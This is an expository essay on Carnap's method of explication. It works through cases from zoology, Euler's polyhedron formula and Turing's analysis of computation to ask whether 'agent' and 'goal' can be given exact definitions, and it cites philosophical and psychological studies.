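# What made historical explications possible, and whether "agent" and "goal" meet the same conditions

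## What explication is, and what would count as a precondition for it

Explication means replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that is similar enough to be used in its place. Physicists, for example, use temperature in place of the everyday "warm" and "cold". Until 2006 astronomers had no binding definition of "planet", and new discoveries in orbit around the sun left them unsure what to call some objects. That year the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. This excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives this as a simple and largely unproblematic case. Mathematics has more ambitious ones, such as Alan Turing's replacement of "what can be calculated by rule" with what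 an abstract machine can compute.

Some explications succeed so well that people forget the original concept was inexact, while others fail. This report asks what was already in place when the successful ones began. The question has practical importance because researchers in several fields would now like to do for "agent" and "goal" what Turing did for calculation.

### Carnap's account

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) named the method "explication". He first used the word in a 1945 paper on probability, according to *Broadening Explication* (Österblom, 2025), and gave his fullest description of the method five years later, in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability*. There he called the inexact starting concept the explicandum and the exact concept that replaces it the explicatum (Carnap, 1950, in *O explikaci*, the chapter's Czech edition). The explicandum may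 come from everyday speech or from an earlier stage of a science.

Carnap observed that an explication gives an exact answer to an inexact question. Asking for the product of 3 and 5 is different, because that question is already exact. If the question behind an explication were exact too, nobody would need the explication. Carnap concluded that it makes no good sense to call an explicatum right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for some purpose. "Success" therefore has to mean something like lasting usefulness.

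Carnap complained that philosophers ask "What is life?" or "What is justice?" and start answering before checking that anyone knows what the question is about. Even an inexact question needs clarifying first, and he proposed doing this informally, with examples, counterexamples and loose paraphrase. One might explain that "salt" is meant in the kitchen sense, not the chemist's wider one, or that "true" covers statements and reports but not true friends. A term is clear enough in practice when a listener can correctly predict how the speaker would apply it in most simple, ordinary cases. One introduces the explicatum, for instance "sodium chloride", only after this clarification.

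Carnap then listed four criteria for a satisfactory explicatum:

- Similarity: people can use the explicatum in most cases where they used the explicandum, although considerable differences are allowed.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use and tie it into a well-built system of scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps in formulating many general statements, which are empirical laws for most concepts and theorems for logical ones.
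- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria permit. In practice this matters only for choosing between candidates that do about equally well on the rest.

Carnap's main example is "fish". In the prescientific sense, the word meant roughly an animal that lives in water, so people who called whales and seals fish were using it correctly. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales and seals. Carnap labels it "piscis" and defines it as a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout life. In his view, the zoologists changed a rule of language because of facts about animals; they did not discover that an old belief about whales was false. They could have chosen another concept, "piscis\*", which would also be exact but would include whales and seals. They chose piscis because the animals it covers share many properties, which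 lets zoologists make more general statements about them, whereas animals that merely live in water have few other properties in common.

Carnap's example is less tidy than he made it. Österblom doubts that piscis\* could have been as exact as piscis, since a definition based on living in water has trouble with animals that spend only part of their time there. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, argues that even if piscis were exactly as vague as fish, zoologists would still have good reason to prefer it because of the animals it groups together. He therefore asks only that an explicatum be no vaguer than its explicandum, whereas Carnap later remarked that greater precision is the one essential requirement. Even if exactness is necessary, it is not enough. Carnap mentions psychologists who defined a quantity through an exact description of tests, found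 no laws connecting it with anything else, and dropped it.

Similarity is the hardest of the four to make precise. Brun shows that the old and new concepts need not share any of their extension, the set of things a concept applies to. Set theorists have identified the number two with {{∅}} and also with {∅, {∅}}. These are different sets, so two cannot be both of them, yet each works for arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a similar example, the ordered pair, from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Mathematicians need (x, y) = (z, w) to hold only if x = z and y = w. The set {{x}, {x, y}} meets that condition, and any other construction that meets it would do as well. In such cases the explicatum serves the old concept's purpose, and nobody had to agree beforehand on which objects the old concept applied to.

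### Conditions that come before the definition

All four criteria are standards for judging a definition, such as piscis, once someone has proposed it. They don't explain why anyone was in a position to find a good candidate. A precondition is a feature of the situation before the definition that helped the explication succeed. For example, the zoologists knew enough anatomy to tell which water animals breathe through gills. Without this knowledge, piscis would have looked no more promising than piscis\*.

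Four candidates for such preconditions deserve examination:

- stable clear cases, meaning examples that competent users of the concept classify the same way before any definition exists;
- a starting concept already close to mathematics, one that people still describe informally but have narrowed to a single reading and apply to well-defined objects;
- agreement on the concept's extension, which goes beyond agreement on a few familiar examples;
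- a community that needed one definition.

These conditions come from separate literatures rather than a standard list, and they may be incomplete. For example, they don't include the zoologists' anatomy.

A criterion is easily confused with a precondition that resembles it. Similarity is a relation between the explicatum and earlier usage, which includes the clear cases, and without some clear cases it would be hard to tell whether an explicatum was similar to anything. The need for a single definition is also a fact about a community, not part of Carnap's method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* points out that different explications of one concept can coexist, for different purposes or in different contexts. Where everyone settled on the same explication, their agreement needs a separate explanation.

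Three tests help to decide whether a candidate counts as a precondition. One is whether the condition existed before the definition or was created by it. Carnap's discussion of temperature, which Österblom quotes at length, shows how easy it is to get this wrong. Someone enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer gives the same reading. Today that person would say "I thought it was warmer, but I was mistaken." Before anyone used thermometers, "warmer" rested directly on such sensations, so the person would not have been mistaken. The word changed its meaning once people accepted temperature. A historian who explained the success of temperature by our present agreement about which rooms are warmer would therefore reverse cause and effect, at least for cases like this one.

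Another test is to check whether a condition was also present in failed attempts. If it was, it was not sufficient for success, and we learn little from its presence in the famous cases. For example, if the psychologists who dropped their measures had also started from clear cases and badly wanted a common definition, neither condition could have been sufficient. This test is probably the hardest to carry out, because abandoned definitions are less well documented than successful ones. Even with good records, a handful of cases would not establish a cause.

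Finally, one should be able to say how the condition helped. It should have made some difference to what people did, for example by ruling out a rival definition or ending a dispute that would otherwise have dragged on. A condition that was merely present at the time doesn't count. The anatomical knowledge clearly meets this requirement, since it gave zoologists their reason for rejecting piscis\*.

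### Whether explication changes the subject

A successful replacement for a concept may still leave the original philosophical puzzle unsolved. The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson raised this objection in 1963, in a volume devoted to Carnap's work. He accepted that scientists replace concepts for scientific purposes. But he argued that a philosophical puzzle about an ordinary concept typically troubles people who already know very well how to use it, and that an exact substitute does not help them. To offer one, he wrote, is "to change the subject", like handing a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

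Carnap replied that people often think they know how to use their words when they don't. He cited Zeno's paradoxes, ancient arguments that motion is impossible because a runner must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. The puzzle can be stated in ordinary language, but resolving it requires a theory of real numbers, the concept of a limit, and a proof that infinitely many positive quantities can have a finite sum, as in 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Carnap also compared natural language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who uses a microtome, an instrument for cutting very thin slices, is not thereby evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife.

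Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, sides with Carnap but thinks this reply fails. Unlike the bacteriologist, who never had a problem about pocketknives, Strawson's inquirer has a problem about the ordinary concept, and a better tool for some other task will not solve it. Maher instead argues that an explication can serve as evidence about the original question. Trying to write an exact counterpart of an ordinary sentence whose truth is in doubt often reveals that the original was ambiguous or incomplete. If the exact concepts have matched the ordinary ones well elsewhere, the truth or falsity of the counterpart is some reason to expect the same of the original. One can also try to translate the proof that settles the counterpart back into ordinary terms and see whether it still convinces.

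Maher illustrates this with the French philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that a law of the form "All F are G" becomes more probable when we find something that is both F and G. Trying to make the claim exact shows that it is incomplete, because whether evidence supports a law depends on what else one knows. Maher therefore adds the condition that there is no background evidence. Philosophers had disagreed about this qualified claim. Maher defined an exact counterpart of confirmation, which he had argued fits the ordinary notion in other cases, and proved that the exact version of Nicod's claim is false. He found that the proof still made intuitive sense in ordinary words.

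Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, answer with a dilemma. If the exact concept differs a good deal from the ordinary one, a proof about it does not carry over to the ordinary one. If the two hardly differ, the exact concept was unnecessary, because the same argument was already available in ordinary words. They find it hard to see how so small a change could even help anyone think of the argument. The second half of the dilemma seems hasty. An argument can be available before anyone has found it, and in Maher's treatment of Nicod's claim the exact proof came before the version in ordinary words. The first half is harder to answer. Schroeder and Preston mention the puzzle of a machine that turns one person into two indistinguishable copies. Our concept of personal identity does not settle which copy, if either, is the original person. An exact concept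 that gave an answer would add something new, and no proof could show that the ordinary concept already contained that answer.

Where ordinary use doesn't settle how to apply a term, as here, the explicator is making a decision, and it makes sense to ask whether that decision suits the purpose. Botanists use "berry" in a sense that excludes strawberries and includes bananas. Brun observes that this sense is useless in a kitchen, where the botanist really has changed the subject, but that this doesn't make it wrong for botany. Explication therefore survives Strawson's objection, provided the explicator can say what the new concept is for.

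### Agents and goals

Many authors have tried to define "agent". In 2009 the cognitive scientists Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, surveyed a string of earlier proposals and complained that most of them lean on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal" that are just as much in need of explanation. Their own starting point is a description they hoped nobody would dispute: an agent is a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment. They draw three conditions from it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, divide the last of these in two, which gives a four-part account:

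- There is a boundary between the system and its surroundings.
- The system is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, and a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not.
- The system has a goal, or some norm that regulates how it deals with its environment.
- Its behavior is adaptive: what it does depends on what it takes in, and serves the goal.

The two papers disagree about the first condition, that an agent be distinct from its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings. If an observer has to draw the boundary, they argue, then the observer is an agent whose own boundary needs explaining, and so on without end. Their model case is a very simple living cell, and they remark that robots usually count as agents only because of how they are built or because a designer finds the description useful.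 That appears to exclude a thermostat, even though it seems to fit the conditions: it is a distinct device, switches the heating on and off, has a set temperature to maintain, and responds to the temperature of the room. Abel and colleagues let the observer draw the boundary, and stress that there are often several plausible places to draw it. For example, when a person holds a stick, the system may include the stick or not, depending on the activity.

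Goals are even more problematic. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. Some further principle is needed to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, want to make the concepts of agent and goal exact because many of their warnings depend on them. For example, it is hard to test the claim that a system has acquired a goal nobody gave it without an agreed way of telling whether it has goals and what they are. Others doubt that agency has a formal definition at all. Even Abel and colleagues, who hope for a mathematical treatment, argue that each of the four conditions holds only relative to arbitrary prior choices.

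## How clear cases guide a definition, in geometry and for agents

Clear cases let people reject a bad definition before anyone has a good one. A polyhedron is roughly a solid with flat faces and straight edges. Suppose someone defined it as a solid with six faces. A pyramid on a square base has five faces, and everyone who uses the word already calls it a polyhedron, so the definition fails. But clear cases leave other questions open, and mathematicians spent much of the nineteenth century arguing about whether less familiar solids counted as polyhedra.

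### Euler's formula and its exceptions

In 1750 the mathematician Leonhard Euler noticed a relation between the numbers of vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a polyhedron. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a square pyramid, 5 − 8 + 5 is also 2. Euler checked various prisms and pyramids, and the natural guess was that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) turned the later history of this guess into a classroom dialogue. The pupils defend positions that real mathematicians had held, and Lakatos names those mathematicians in the footnotes.

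The teacher begins with a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. For the cube it runs as follows:

1. Imagine that the cube is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. There are still 8 vertices and 12 edges but only 5 faces, so V − E + F has fallen from 2 to 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each of the 5 remaining faces, so that the flat map consists of triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged: 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
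3. Take the triangles away one at a time, working from the outside. Each removal costs either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. Neither changes the total, provided one chooses an order that doesn't break the map in two. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the face from step 1 gives 2.

Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought that Cauchy had settled the matter. But within two years Simon Lhuilier published exceptions, including a solid shaped like a picture frame. A square frame with diagonal joints at its corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. (The joints count as edges. Without them the sum would be 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, but only if the ring-shaped front and back each counted as one face, and a ring is not a polygon.) Cauchy's proof fails for the frame at its first step, which is to cut out one face and lay the rest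 flat. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) explains that a rubber frame would inflate into a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. A rubber cube would inflate into a sphere. A torus with one face cut out still cannot be laid flat.

Lhuilier found another exception in a friend's mineral collection, where some clear crystals had a second crystal inside them. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow in its interior has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as a plain cube, so V − E + F = 4.

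In 1794, Adrien-Marie Legendre defined a polyhedron as any solid bounded by flat faces. Both exceptions fit that definition, but not everyone accepted them as polyhedra. When Lakatos's pupils start to quarrel over this, the teacher admits to having assumed that they could all tell polyhedra from other things.

### What mathematicians could do about the picture frame

In *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, Shapiro (2025) distinguishes four responses to the troublesome solids. One was to deny that they were polyhedra. In 1890 Ernest de Jonquières argued that the nested cubes were two separate polyhedra. To exclude the frame, he required that through any point in space there be some plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon. A point inside the frame's tunnel fails this requirement, because every plane through it cuts the frame in two separate places. Lakatos notes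 that the requirement also excludes some solids that have no tunnel and obey the formula. Richard Baltzer had gone further in 1860 and suggested that solids that break the formula were not genuine polyhedra, which makes the formula true by definition.

A mathematician could also keep the broad meaning of the word and narrow the theorem, for instance to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The narrower theorem is true, but it leaves out many solids that satisfy the formula. An L-shaped block is not convex, yet it has 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces, and 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. Or the mathematician could decide that the concept was too untidy for mathematics and work on something else.

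Lhuilier instead looked for a formula that also covered the exceptions. San José State University's online account of the theorem gives it as V − E + F = 2 − 2G, where G is the number of tunnels. This gives 2 for the cube and 0 for the frame. The nested cubes have two separate surfaces, and counting 2 for each gives 4. The exceptions were evidence that V − E + F depends on the number of tunnels and separate surfaces.

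### Open texture

Shapiro explains the dispute using open texture, a notion the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. A word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's past use nor the facts about the object settle whether the word applies. Waismann imagined finding a cat in the next room that later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and our use of "cat" does not settle which.

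*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) takes a more realistic example, "mother", from a dictionary of philosophy. In the past, the woman who produced the egg was also the woman who carried the child. When medicine allowed these to be different women, past use of the word did not determine which was the mother. Speakers can decide the new cases, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

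Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we know where the doubtful cases lie, and could agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 meters. Open texture involves cases that nobody has thought of, so we can't draw such a line through them in advance.

Waismann believed that mathematical terms were closed, because someone who gives the three sides of a triangle has described it completely. Shapiro argued in 2006, and again in 2025, that "polyhedron" is a counterexample, and he makes the same claim about computability in the early 1930s. Euclid proved theorems about polyhedra without defining the general term, and his practice did not determine whether a picture frame counted as one. Legendre defined the term before Lhuilier raised that question, but his definition evidently had not fixed how everyone used the word, since almost a century later Jonquières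 could still appeal to the "ordinary sense of the word".

All the rival definitions in Lakatos's dialogue count cubes, pyramids and prisms as polyhedra. Mathematicians continued to accept these clear cases throughout the dispute while they decided what to do about borderline ones.

Mathematicians could not make those decisions from the core cases alone. Familiar polyhedra differ in size, regularity and number of faces, yet all satisfy Euler's formula, so none of these features matters to it. But none of these polyhedra has a tunnel, and examples cannot show whether a feature matters if they are all alike in that respect. Mathematicians identified the relevant feature from Cauchy's proof, which works only if the surface can be laid flat. They could also count the vertices, edges and faces of the frame without first deciding whether it was a polyhedron.

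### Clear cases of agency

For agency, the clearest cases are adult humans, who are agents, and rocks, which are not. Thermostats, bacteria, companies and language models are disputed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we may explain even a thermostat's behavior by its beliefs and desires. Some AI researchers count a system as goal-directed only if it searches through possible plans, which a thermostat does not do.

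Researchers have nonetheless used clear cases to reject definitions. One proposal defines a system's goal as the utility function its choices maximize, where a utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this would make everything goal-directed, because whatever a system does, it maximizes the function that assigns 1 to exactly that course of events and 0 to every other. Shah also thought that "human well-being" should count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not, but admitted having no theory that separated them. Shah used these examples as one uses the pyramid against the six-faced definition.

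Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has suggested that intuitions serve philosophy as experimental data serve science: a theory should mostly agree with them in simple and obvious cases. A definition may override an intuition, but it had better fit most of the others. A 2021 review of the literature on goal-directedness took up this suggestion and extracted five tests for any proposed definition:

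- Goals cannot include every possible utility function.
- The more goal-directed a system is, the more we gain by predicting it from its goals rather than from its mechanism.
- A more goal-directed system adapts better when its surroundings change.
- It takes account of consequences further in the future.
- It pursues its goal more efficiently, although it needs only a minimal ability to achieve it. A poor chess player still has the goal of winning.

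These tests are less secure than the verdict on the pyramid. Apart from the first, they are generalizations about goal-directed systems, and no example that everyone accepts would refute someone who disagrees with them. The reviewers found the demand for far-sightedness almost exclusively in AI alignment, where long-term plans are a main source of concern. Elsewhere, a system that considers only immediate consequences can still be goal-directed. One reader rejected the whole method and proposed looking for a definition on which the standard arguments about AI risk make sense, and giving up the arguments if there is none. On this proposal, a definition has to serve a purpose, as the botanist's definition of "berry" does when it excludes strawberries, but it doesn't have to match ordinary usage.

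### How people classify borderline agents

Psychologists have asked members of the public about such cases. In 2007 Heather Gray and colleagues had 2,399 people each compare pairs of characters on one of 18 mental capacities, according to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*. The answers varied along two dimensions, which the researchers called "experience" and "agency". Experience covered capacities such as hunger, fear and pain, while agency covered self-control, planning, memory, communication and morality.

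*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) adapted this survey for 975 US adults. Each participant saw about half of 26 entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each entity could "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it could exercise self-control. An entity's score is the average of the two ratings. A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. The 14 AI systems ranged from 22, for a robot puppy named Jennie, to 39, for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. All of them scored above a river and a hard drive, and below an ant, a cat and a corporation.

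The ratings at the two ends of the scale are what one would expect, but those in the middle are harder to interpret. Participants rated Cicero clearly below an ant and about level with a human toddler. Perhaps the question about self-control lowered the toddler's score, in which case the scale partly measures maturity. The descriptions may also have influenced the answers, since participants read that a program called AgentGPT could achieve complex goals. Cicero's average of 39 could mean that most participants considered it a weak agent, or that some considered it a strong agent and others not an agent at all.

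A comparison between cultures gives reason to doubt even one end of the scale. For *Grounding principles for inferring agency* (2017), ojalehto, Medin and García interviewed 24 adults of the Ngöbe, an indigenous people of Panama, and 35 US college students. Participants ranked photographs of 14 entities on each of six capacities (memory, communication, morality, hunger, pain and fear) and could leave out any they thought lacked the capacity. The table gives the average rate at which each group included each kind of entity.

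| Kind of entity | Ngöbe adults | US students |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95% | 99% |
| Animals | 98% | 98% |
| Plants | 70% | 39% |
| Nonliving natural things (sun, ocean, rocks) | 31% | 4% |
| Computers and robots | 15% | 24% |
| Tote bag | 7% | 0% |

Both groups included humans and animals and almost always left out the tote bag, but they disagreed about most of the cases in between. The Ngöbe participants were not more inclusive in every case, since they included computers and robots somewhat less often than the students did. Language does not seem to explain the difference, because 11 of the students did the task in Spanish, as the Ngöbe participants did, and answered no differently from the other students. The Ngöbe participants' overall rate of inclusion was 46% when the interviewers asked about, for example, hunger, and 60% when they asked about hunger for food. The students' answers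 hardly changed with the wording.

In an earlier experiment with 11 people from each group, ojalehto and colleagues examined the reasons participants gave. The Ngöbe participants referred to directed behavior, such as a plant's growth, about 4.3 times per hundred words, compared with 0.9 times for the students. The students more often referred to consciousness (1.3 times against 0.2) and took humans as the standard of comparison (2.7 against 0.8). Many Ngöbe participants thought a dog's barking was enough to show that it communicates, while students often wanted to know whether the dog intended to send a message.

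These samples are small, and being able to feel pain or hunger is not the same as having goals. Still, the two groups agreed about humans and animals, explained that agreement differently, and then extended the concept to different cases.

Scientists' published usage is divided too. Researchers in artificial life, who try to reproduce features of living things in machines and software, commonly apply "agent" to robots and programs that sense, act and learn. *Generative models of living development* contrasts this with a stricter usage, in which genuine agency can be established only with evidence of a first-person perspective, and behavior alone is not enough. Segundo Ortin and Calvo quote a critic who thinks plants and bacteria "decide" only in a figurative sense. At the other extreme, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* requires neither a brain nor an evolutionary history for agency.

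### A stable core, or a single species

"Agent" may be in the same position as "polyhedron" was in 1812. The clear cases are settled, since nobody doubts that adult humans are agents, and the disputes are about borderline cases such as thermostats and bacteria. If so, researchers could decide the borderline cases to suit their purposes, and disagreement about those cases wouldn't prevent a good definition.

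On a less optimistic reading, the clear cases of agency vary too little to guide a definition. According to *Interrogating artificial agency*, philosophers long took the agency of healthy adult humans for granted and asked what it consists in. The question of which other things are agents became pressing only with infants, animals and AI. *Grounding cognition* says that the dominant strategy in cognitive science has likewise been to start from distinctively human activities. But adult humans are alive and conscious, have bodies, use language, make plans and pursue goals, and rocks have none of these traits. Comparing humans with rocks therefore cannot show which of these traits makes something an agent. The familiar polyhedra similarly left it unclear whether a solid with a tunnel counts as a polyhedron, but they varied in most other ways.

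This second reading is overstated in two respects. Animals, which don't use human language, also belong to the core, at least for the people ojalehto and colleagues interviewed. Human behavior also supplies contrasts. Barandiaran and colleagues do not count a person's involuntary tremors as agency, because a tremor can't succeed or fail by any norm of the person's own. A person with a tremor is just as alive and conscious as someone reaching for a glass, so neither life nor consciousness can explain the difference. Psychologists have also distinguished habits from goal-directed behavior for more than fifty years, in both rodents and humans. Habits run automatically and tend to persist when circumstances change, whereas goal-directed behavior adjusts. These contrasts support the review's test of adaptation much better than a comparison with rocks could.

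Clear cases guide a definition of "agent" only for living things with nervous systems. The contrast between reaching and trembling shows what else agency requires in a creature that is already alive and conscious. It does not show whether the same organization of behavior would be enough in something that is neither. Robots and language models raise this question. Like the medical advances that divided the meaning of "mother", they separate features that had always come together.

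The picture frame also raised a new question, but mathematicians could count its vertices, edges and faces before classifying it. We can similarly measure behavior before deciding whether something is an agent. For example, *Grounding cognition* reports that bacteria respond to chemical gradients across concentrations that vary by five orders of magnitude. Mathematicians could use Lhuilier's formula to infer something about a solid from their count, but no accepted theory lets us do the same with measurements of adaptive behavior. Without such a theory, a definition that requires consciousness and one that requires only directed behavior can classify every person, dog and tote bag the same way and still classify a robot differently.

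## Starting from a concept that is already half mathematical

When Alan Turing set out to define what people can calculate by rule, he started from the idea of an effective method, which logicians had been refining for decades, rather than from everyday talk of working things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists the usual conditions. An effective method, such as long division, consists of a finite number of exact instructions and produces its result in a finite number of steps. A person could carry it out with only pencil and paper, and would need no insight or ingenuity.

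This description is still informal, because it doesn't explain what counts as ingenuity. But such a method starts and ends with numbers or strings of symbols, and mathematicians already knew how to reason exactly about both. A concept that is informal but this close to mathematics is semi-technical. With such a concept, one can turn informal limits into exact conditions, as Turing did, and sometimes prove that an exact definition fits the concept.

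### Turing's clerk

In 1936 a "computer" was a person. Thousands of people did calculations by rote for businesses, governments and research establishments, and Turing designed his machines as an idealized description of their work. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, asked what such a clerk could possibly do in the course of computing a number. He removed whatever seemed inessential and limited the rest:

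1. Paper: the clerk writes on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. People sometimes use both dimensions of the page, but they never have to, so a single strip of squares (a tape) is enough.
2. Symbols: there are only finitely many different symbols. This costs the clerk little, because a sequence of symbols can do the work of a new one.
3. Sight: the clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
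4. Memory: the clerk has only finitely many relevant states of mind. Anyone who needs more can write notes on the tape.
5. Steps: all the work breaks down into simple operations. Each one changes at most one symbol, or shifts the clerk's attention to squares within a fixed distance of those just observed, and it may also change the clerk's state of mind.
6. Rules: the state of mind and the observed symbols together determine the next operation and the next state of mind.

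Turing gave reasons for these limits, some of them mathematical. In a footnote on the second limit, he treated a symbol as a patch of ink inside a square and measured the difference between two symbols by how much ink would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. If there were infinitely many symbols, some would differ by arbitrarily little, and the clerk would confuse them.

He also considered an objection to the fifth. A mathematician who reads "by Theorem 12" seems to jump straight back to that theorem, however many pages away it is. Turing replied that this works only for short labels. A reader looking for Theorem 157767733443477 would have to compare the numbers figure by figure, which is again a series of small steps.

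With these limits in place, Turing could replace the clerk with a machine. The machine has one internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind, and it observes as many squares as the clerk does. He then observed that a simpler machine, which scans one square at a time and moves one square left or right, can compute the same sequence. A table describes such a machine completely, by giving an action and a next state for every combination of state and scanned symbol that can arise. Turing's first example prints 0 1 0 1 … forever, leaving every second square free:

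| State | Symbol scanned | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | none | move right | 3 |
| 3 | none | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | none | move right | 1 |

"State of mind" is the least mathematical item in the analysis, and Turing offered a way to do without it. Suppose the clerk does only one step at a sitting, writes a note explaining how to do the next step and how to write the next note, then goes away and forgets everything. The note replaces the state of mind, so the whole condition of the work at any moment is one string of symbols, consisting of the tape followed by the note.

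Turing admitted that arguments of this sort are appeals to intuition and therefore "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". De Benedetto (2022), in *Frameworks, Models, and Case Studies*, draws on the logician Wilfried Sieg to separate two steps in Turing's argument. Turing first narrowed calculation to what a limited clerk can do, and then argued that a machine can do anything this clerk can. Sieg reduces the clerk's limits to two. The clerk can immediately recognize only a bounded number of symbol configurations, and can change only those he or she immediately recognizes. Someone could accept that machines can imitate such a clerk and still doubt that all calculation by rule respects these limits.

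The American logician Alonzo Church had published an exact definition of calculability a few months before Turing. His proposal, which became known as Church's thesis, identified the calculable functions of positive integers with the recursive functions, which one can build from trivial functions, such as adding one, by a few fixed operations. Church's concept was as close to mathematics as Turing's, since its inputs and outputs were also numbers. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Kurt Gödel called an early version of the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's work.

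Church argued that a calculation proceeds in steps, and that if each step is recursive, the whole function is too. But De Benedetto repeats Sieg's objection that Church gave no reason to think each step must be recursive. Turing supplied the reason by describing how a clerk calculates. So a convincing definition required exact inputs and outputs and also a description of what happens between them.

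Even the inputs and outputs of a Turing machine raise a difficulty, because they are strings, and Rescorla (2007) stresses that a string of strokes is not a number. To say which numerical function a machine computes, one must first choose a notation, and some notations would make uncomputable functions count as computable. For example, no machine can identify the members of certain sets of numbers in decimal notation, but if a notation put a star at the start of the numerals for those members and no others, a machine could identify them by checking for the star. To exclude this notation, one has to require that people can work out the numeral for a given number by rule, which is the idea Turing wanted to define. Rescorla concludes that the analysis is circular. The circularity does little harm in practice, because nobody doubts that we can write tally marks or decimal digits by rule, but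 it means that part of the informal concept remains in the exact one.

### Squeezing arguments

It may seem impossible to prove that an informal concept has exactly the same extension as a mathematical one. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, describes a way to do it that goes back to the logician Georg Kreisel in the 1960s. Let I be the informal concept. One looks for two exact concepts, S and N, such that:

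1. Everything that is S is I, so being S is sufficient for being I.
2. Everything that is I is N, so being N is necessary for being I.
3. Everything that is N is S.

Let |X| be the extension of X. Then these give |S| ⊆ |I| ⊆ |N| ⊆ |S|. The three extensions are therefore identical, even though nobody has defined I.

The first two premises are often easy to satisfy. For example, every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet. These two facts do not fix the extension of "tall", because many men are over five feet but not over seven. The third premise makes a squeezing argument unusual. It involves only exact concepts, so mathematicians can hope to prove it as an ordinary theorem if S and N belong to a theory in which such proofs are possible.

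Kreisel's example concerns first-order logic, which studies words such as "not", "and", "if", "all" and "some", where "all" and "some" range over objects. An argument is valid in virtue of its form if no reinterpretation of the remaining words makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The argument "everyone admires someone, so there is someone whom everyone admires" is not valid. If the objects are numbers and "admires" means "is smaller than", the premise is true because every number is smaller than some number, but the conclusion is false because no number is larger than all numbers.

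This explanation of validity leaves something open. It does not tell us which reinterpretations are legitimate, or how large a universe of objects we may use. Set theorists discuss collections too large to be sets, and it is unclear whether an interpretation may range over one of those. The squeezing argument settles the extension of "valid" without answering this question:

1. If an argument has a proof in a standard system of rules, it is valid. Each rule preserves truth under every interpretation, so a chain of them does too.
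2. If an argument is valid, it has no counterexample in the natural numbers, such as the one about "smaller than". People who disagree about enormous collections can still agree that a counterexample among the numbers 0, 1, 2, … is a genuine one.
3. If an argument has no counterexample in the natural numbers, it has a proof. This follows from the usual proof of the completeness theorem, which Gödel first established in 1929.

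Suppose an argument failed only in an interpretation too large to be a set. It would be invalid and so have no proof, and by the third step it would already have a counterexample in the natural numbers. Interpretations too large to be sets therefore make no difference to which arguments are valid. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) reconstructs Kreisel's own version, in which the necessary condition was truth in every structure that is a set. There, the completeness theorem similarly rules out an argument that fails only in a larger interpretation.

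Second-order logic, which also generalizes about properties of objects, has no such theorem, because no system of rules proves all of its valid arguments. So the third step is unavailable, although the informal concept is just as close to mathematics as before. A semi-technical concept makes it possible to look for a squeezing argument but does not guarantee that one exists.

### Three levels of a concept

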